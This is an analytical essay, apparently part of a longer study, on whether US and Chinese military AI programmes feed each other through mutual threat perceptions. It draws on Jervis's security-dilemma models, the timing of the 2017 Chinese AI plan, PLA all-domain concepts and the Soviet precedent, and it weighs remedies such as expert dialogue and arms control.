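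*Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a November study for CSIS, offers newer evidence on the PLA as a whole. It draws partly on interviews with military operators from six places, including the United States, Japan and Taiwan, who had dealt with the PLA directly. It concludes that the PLA could have serious trouble with "dynamic targeting", which means quickly finding, striking and assessing targets that nobody had planned for. American commanders want Maven to speed up this kind of work.

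The PLA also divides command between a military commander and a political commissar, which could slow decisions in combat. Software that recommends a strike within seconds is less useful if the two officers then disagree about it. Corruption is a further risk because it leads to defective weapons and falsified training records.

Jones and colleagues looked for Chinese weaknesses to balance a literature that they think concentrates overwhelmingly on Chinese strengths. They still call China a "formidable" challenge, and they want the United States and its allies to speed up production of cheap underwater drones. Evidence of Chinese weakness, like evidence of strength, can apparently support a request for new American weapons.

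The Pentagon reports the PLA's problems, though seldom in the most prominent places. Officials described the "Five Incapables" in the 2022 edition, a phrase in PLA media for commanders who cannot, among other things, judge a situation or make operational decisions. They wrote several pages about corruption in the 2025 edition. Of the 42 military members of the party's Central Committee chosen in 2022, eight had already lost their posts or were under investigation.

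The US Department of War writes in the executive summary of its 2025 report that China expects that by the end of 2027 it will be able to win a war over Taiwan. Much later in the report, officials judge that China's leaders "remain unsure of the PLA's readiness" to seize Taiwan while holding off the United States. The summary mentions neither this doubt nor corruption.

### Planning for intentions

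Officials can reply that Congress told them to look ahead. The law requires the annual reports to cover the current state of the PLA's technology and its "probable future course" over the next 20 years. Military networks take years to build, so a planner who waits for a rival to field a working system may respond too late. Hu Xiaofeng reasoned similarly when he warned that China might never catch up with American military AI.

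The PLA also shows signs of working on its weaknesses. Varma (2026), in *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, reports that Xi called for rigorous, combat-oriented testing and evaluation when he addressed the Politburo in July 2026. Poor testing was one of the obstacles described by the writers Bresnick cites. The Pentagon similarly says that the anti-corruption purges may disrupt the PLA for now but leave it a better fighting force.

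This reasoning gives planners almost no grounds to lower their estimate of the threat, because it treats Chinese progress as confirming the threat and Chinese failure as only postponing it. One remedy would be to state in advance what the PLA should have in service by a given date if the warnings are right. The Pentagon's 2022 forecast of "some intelligentized capabilities" within a decade has a date, but a single working drone swarm would fulfil it.

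## Whether each side's reading drives the other's programmes

According to premises 2 and 4 of the feedback claim, each side's reading of the other shapes policy, in the PLA and in the Pentagon. According to premise 5, each side's response then becomes new evidence for the other. These causal claims are hard to establish because the PLA's weapons plans are secret and both militaries had several reasons to want AI. Citations alone are not enough, since Chinese officers and American officials could cite each other for years without changing what either country builds.

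### Spirals and deterrence

In a security dilemma, two states arm in response to each other's precautions, and both end up less safe. Uncertainty about what the other side's weapons are for is enough to cause this, even if neither state is aggressive or wrong about the weapons themselves.

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Military AI is hard to classify as defensive or offensive. Software that finds missile launchers in satellite images could help a state stop an attack or begin one.

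Jervis contrasted two models of conflict in a 1976 book, and which one fits depends on what the rival wants. In the spiral model, frightened states mistake each other's precautions for hostility, so threats make matters worse and reassurance helps. In the deterrence model, the danger comes from an aggressor that thinks its opponents are too weak or irresolute to resist, so concessions encourage it.

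The spiral and deterrence models both predict that the United States and China will build military AI and cite each other as the reason, so their doing so does not show which model is right. The models differ on the effect of a slowdown, which neither military has tried. Under the spiral model, a believable American slowdown would weaken the case for haste in Beijing. Under the deterrence model, a Chinese leadership determined to take Taiwan would use the slowdown to get ahead, while a visible American lead would make it more cautious.

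China would adjust its programmes to American ones whether it was driven by ambition or by fear, so the feedback claim doesn't depend on the spiral model. In the spiral model, fear drives the adjustment, so reassurance could slow it.

### The case for feedback

In a 2019 essay for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, Kania called the two countries' perceptions of each other "a key influence" on their AI efforts. In her account, AlphaGo and the first steps towards an American AI strategy made Beijing more afraid of falling behind, and the Third Offset "intensified" the PLA's search for new directions. China's rise in AI then strengthened calls for an American strategy.

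Kania also said that AI might make the dilemma worse because it often improves existing equipment in ways that outsiders cannot see. For example, a Chinese company once flew 1,374 drones together, but the number did not show how much the drones could do on their own. She argued that this uncertainty can lead each side to overestimate the other and invest more.

Her essay also contains evidence that the PLA was not simply reacting. She treats its AI plans as a continuation of decades of modernization, and notes that a state programme funded early AI research from the late 1980s. One of her notes cites a Xinhua report of 30 August 2014 that Xi had called for military innovation, eleven weeks before Hagel announced the Third Offset.

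The Lancaster study, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, goes further, concluding that the Third Offset and AlphaGo created a sense of insecurity that compelled China to react. It also warns that the two countries' anxieties could become "a self-fulfilling prophecy" and lead to a conflict between nuclear powers. But its evidence is 140 academic articles, which the researchers say do not represent the Chinese military's official position. The articles therefore don't prove that the Chinese government shares this anxiety, still less that it changed its weapons plans in response.

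The Lancaster researchers attribute the Biden administration's restrictions on selling advanced chips to China partly to American talk of losing the AI race. Those restrictions have since become part of a Chinese argument for mobilization. The Star's *How China is beating the US in new weapons race* (2026) quotes Wu Ji and colleagues at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology on a "new nationwide mobilisation system" for defence science. They say the United States is imposing "increasingly stringent technology controls" to contain China.

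This is one of the better examples of one side's reading of the other driving its own programmes, because the Chinese researchers cite the American chip controls directly. However, they do not make policy and may be justifying a system that Beijing wanted anyway. The controls also deprive China of chips it needs, so Beijing had reason to respond whatever it thought of American intentions.

### The White House reports and China's AI plan

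In October 2016 the White House published a national plan for AI research, one of three AI reports the Obama administration issued late that year. On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030.

In *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future*, a 2017 *Foreign Policy* article, Gregory Allen and Kania called China's AI plan "strikingly similar" to US policy. Both governments wanted more long-term research funding, closer work with private companies, more trained specialists and attention to AI's risks. Allen and Kania wrote that a reader might understandably think the Chinese drafters had the White House reports in front of them.

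Almost any government trying to build an AI industry would want these things. Allen and Kania say the similarities extend to many specific policies, which would be better evidence of copying, but they do not go through those policies in their article.

The Chinese plan's opening section says that "the world's major developed countries" are treating AI as a major strategy and issuing plans for it, but does not name the United States (translation by Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017, *Full Translation*). The drafters probably had the White House reports in mind, among others.

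China had begun making AI policy before those reports appeared. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) writes that the head of Baidu, a Chinese search company, was campaigning for a "China Brain" project as early as 2015. According to the Wilson Center (2017), the government issued a robotics plan in April 2016. A three-year AI plan followed in May, and CSET's translation of the *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* shows that the plan was drafted to carry out a 2015 State Council directive. In August, a five-year science plan also called for progress in AI.

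Some of the 2017 plan's vocabulary has a Chinese source too. The keywords of Pan (2016), *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, include big data, crowd intelligence, cross-media, hybrid human-machine intelligence and autonomous intelligent systems. The same five ideas appear together in the State Council's goals for 2020, with "swarm" in place of "crowd" in the English translation. Pan's article came out in December 2016, so he could have read the White House reports, but the plan's drafters did not need to take these ideas from a US source.

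Domestic politics also shaped China's AI plan. In *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers compares the plan to a "Santa's list" and traces it to China's habit of central planning. Military modernization was one of several goals, which also included controlling health care costs for an ageing population. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster see signs of involvement by the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and had tied AI to almost every notable programme in its field.

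The White House reports probably affected the timing and content of the Chinese plan, but they did not start Chinese AI policy. The plan is mostly civilian. It calls for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and military equipment, but reveals little about how the PLA chose its priorities.

The American response is easier to trace. Allen and Kania cited the Chinese plan when they criticized the Trump administration's proposal to cut AI research at the National Science Foundation by 10 per cent, to $175 million. In December 2017 *China Is On a Whole-of-Nation Push for AI*, an article listed by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), urged the United States to match the Chinese effort. The government launched the American AI Initiative in February 2019, and Kania says concern about China had influenced calls for such a strategy. This is close to a case of each side's plans shaping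 the other's, but it mainly concerns civilian research, and American influence on the Chinese plan was only partial.

### All-domain concepts in order of date

The military concepts are a closer test of the claim. One military might cite its rival's earlier move, make a similar one, or merely act later.

| Date | Move | Link to the rival's earlier move |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Xi tells the PLA's ground force to move towards "all-domain operations" | Cannot be a response to Multi-Domain Battle, which had not yet appeared |
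| October 2016 | First American paper on Multi-Domain Battle | Comes after Xi's speech; he seems to have meant something different by "domain" |
| November 2017 to spring 2018 | Two PLA authors analyse the American concept, then publish their own account of all-domain operations | Discusses the American concept directly, and later resembles it |
| 2019 | The Pentagon begins JADC2 | Comes after the PLA articles, but continues American work on battle networks from the 1970s |
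| 2021 | The PLA begins discussing MDPW | Comes after JADC2 and resembles it in combining forces across domains; no known citation |

The two PLA authors provide the only direct link, and they were writing articles, not setting policy.

The lack of a known citation linking MDPW to JADC2 proves little, because official Chinese texts seldom say what they are responding to, and a secret PLA paper on MDPW could mention JADC2. In the introduction to Cheung and Mahnken's *The Gathering Pacific Storm* (2018), Tai Ming Cheung, a specialist on China's defence industry, points out that the 2015 defence white paper's passage on competition in military technology did not mention the United States. He attributes such caution to Beijing's wish for a calm environment for developing its economy.

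### How American programmes enter Chinese weapons plans

Cheung has also described how Chinese leaders' fears lead to the development of weapons. *Priorities, Policies, and Budgets for China's Defense Modernization* (Cheung, 2023), testimony to a US congressional commission, begins with the Military Strategic Guidelines, which the Central Military Commission oversees. The guidelines identify China's main opponent, the most likely place for war, the kind of war to prepare for and the priorities for building the force. Some internal PLA writings suggest that the United States became the main opponent in the 2000s. The guidelines have identified Taiwan as the most likely place for war since the early 1990s.

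Planners turn the guidelines into a 20-year weapons strategy, a ten-year outline and five-year plans. For the long-term strategy, they compare military and technological trends abroad with China's own capabilities. At this stage they would presumably consider an American programme such as Maven as one of those trends, alongside China's industrial capacity and its plans for Taiwan.

The PLA's next five-year plan after Hagel's 2014 speech came in 2016. The national plan for 2021 to 2025 called for faster integration of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. This order of events fits premise 2, but the weapons plans that could confirm it are classified.

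Beijing can also react quickly. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, China set up the "995" leading group to oversee major weapons projects, especially those meant for strategic deterrence. This is clear evidence that an American action changed Chinese weapons policy, but China was responding to a bombing rather than to a new concept or software programme.

The Third Offset seems to have had a less direct effect. Cheung describes the official Chinese response as wait-and-see, while China continued to build asymmetric weapons. He and Thomas Mahnken expected Beijing to keep to its own priorities and avoid being drawn too far into an action-reaction cycle. Kania could still be right that the strategy made military innovation more urgent for the PLA, since a government can reorder its priorities without matching each of its rival's projects.

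The strongest evidence on the American side concerns Chinese missiles. Work said in 2015 that thinking about the Third Offset began in the early 2010s, when the Pentagon set up an office to study advanced capabilities in the western Pacific. Cheung notes that only China was developing such capabilities there. In January 2015 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told Congress about Chinese missiles designed to hit aircraft carriers and airfields. He also listed electronic, cyber and anti-satellite weapons, but not AI.

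Chinese capabilities therefore shaped an American programme, but intelligentization did not. Maven's origins do not support premise 4 either, because its first task was to process drone video for the campaign against Islamic State.

### Other explanations

The two militaries may be responding to the same technology rather than to each other. The Strategy Bridge's *From the Third U.S. Offset to China’s First Offset* argues that when both countries prioritise the same fields, "innovations may take place simultaneously". Japan and the European Union have also written AI strategies, which can be explained without an arms race between them. The Chinese articles in the Lancaster sample mention the United States more often than all other countries combined. America's lead in AI might explain this, though shared technology does not.

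Competition for money is another possible cause. Cheung thinks there is "almost certainly intensive bureaucratic rivalry" over China's five-year plans, because they commit funds for long periods. Baidu and the science ministry both stood to gain from a national AI programme. Citing a foreign rival's progress helps in such contests, but only if the officials who control the money already worry about that rival. Budget politics can therefore produce what looks like a feedback loop between the two militaries, but it can also strengthen a real one.

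A third explanation is that PLA modernization has followed its own course since the 1991 Gulf War. According to Prospect, the PLA has worked since the 1990s on asymmetric weapons that exploit American vulnerabilities. This accounts for MDPW better than a sudden reaction to JADC2 does. But that course was still a response to the United States, prompted by watching the Gulf War rather than by a Pentagon plan. As Wood points out, the PLA's goal of full informatization by 2020 depended on being able to deal with the precision warfare that the United States had demonstrated in that war.

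It is also possible that each side is responding to what the other can really do. In their 2019 CNAS report, Work and Grant based their warning on what the Chinese military had achieved in little more than two decades. This explanation is convincing for missiles and ships, which foreign analysts can often see and count, but less so for AI, because software quality is hard to judge from outside.

Even if each military's fears about the other's AI programmes are accurate, they could still drive its own programmes, since a security dilemma can arise without either side misjudging the other's weapons. But accurate fears would weaken the argument that better information could end the competition.

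A Chinese planning document that cited Maven to justify a project would be much stronger evidence for premise 2 than another article about Maven. The equivalent for premise 4 would be an American programme that officials expanded because of a specific finding about intelligentization and had not already planned to expand.

### The Soviet precedent

During the Cold War, one side's reading of a rival's weapons did change the rival's thinking. From the mid-1970s the United States developed precision weapons and sensors to deal with the Soviet army's "second echelons", the waves of troops that would follow the first attack into western Europe. Adamsky writes in *The Culture of Military Innovation* that the Americans spent about a decade building such technology without rethinking the nature of war.

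Soviet theorists did that rethinking, arguing that precision weapons and information technology together would produce a "military-technical revolution". Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Sunday Book Review The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010) summarizes Dima Adamsky's explanation that these theorists were inclined to see the history of war as a series of revolutions. The theorists expected the usual distinction between attack and defence to disappear.

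Analysts in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition, later developed the Soviet idea into the American "revolution in military affairs". The Americans had built the weapons, but they learned partly from the Soviets how much those weapons might change warfare.

This supports only part of the feedback claim, that a reading can influence thinking in the country it describes. As Adamsky writes in his chapter on *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, the Soviets were ahead in theory but "never implemented" it. Their reading influenced American thought, but they did not build the forces it called for.

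Like the Soviet theorists, PLA writers treat American technology as the start of a new era, and American analysts are again reading what a rival has written. China is better placed than the Soviet Union was to turn theory into equipment because it has large AI companies. Even so, the Soviet case shows that militaries do not always build what their theorists describe.

### Remedies and the risk of exploitation

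If Chinese planners do learn from American programmes, they might also learn caution. The Lancaster researchers suggest that the United States could use its influence to set good norms for military AI, such as keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. Allen and Kania similarly thought that Chinese copying could be useful if it spread an understanding of AI's risks. The 2017 plan calls for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI, which is somewhat encouraging but does not show how the PLA tests its weapons.

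Talks between experts could ease fears that come from uncertainty. Kania argued that both countries have an interest in preventing accidental escalation, whatever their disagreements. The experts could discuss how they test targeting software, or what a commander should do when it fails, without revealing the software itself.

Allen's CNAS report (2019) described a senior scholar at a PLA think tank who privately supported "mechanisms that are similar to arms control" for AI in cybersecurity and military robotics. The scholar also warned that AI is cheap, spreads easily and "cannot be monitored easily". Inspectors can count missile silos, but a military could change what a drone does by updating its software after an inspection. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little sign of an arms control agreement between the two countries.

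Cheung and Mahnken favour a more competitive approach, in which the United States would use its advantages in geography, alliances, technology and doctrine to impose heavy costs on China and so influence what it does. This requires China to respond to American moves, so it deliberately uses the feedback that the other remedies are meant to reduce. The Chinese writers who called the Third Offset a trap feared a very similar strategy.

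The objection to restraint is that China could exploit it, as the deterrence model predicts. This objection is much stronger against limits on how quickly or independently AI may select targets than against better testing or human control of nuclear launches, because a country benefits from avoiding accidents even if its rival takes more risks. If the PLA secretly ignored a targeting limit, the United States might find out only during a war over Taiwan, when following the limit could slow its own forces.
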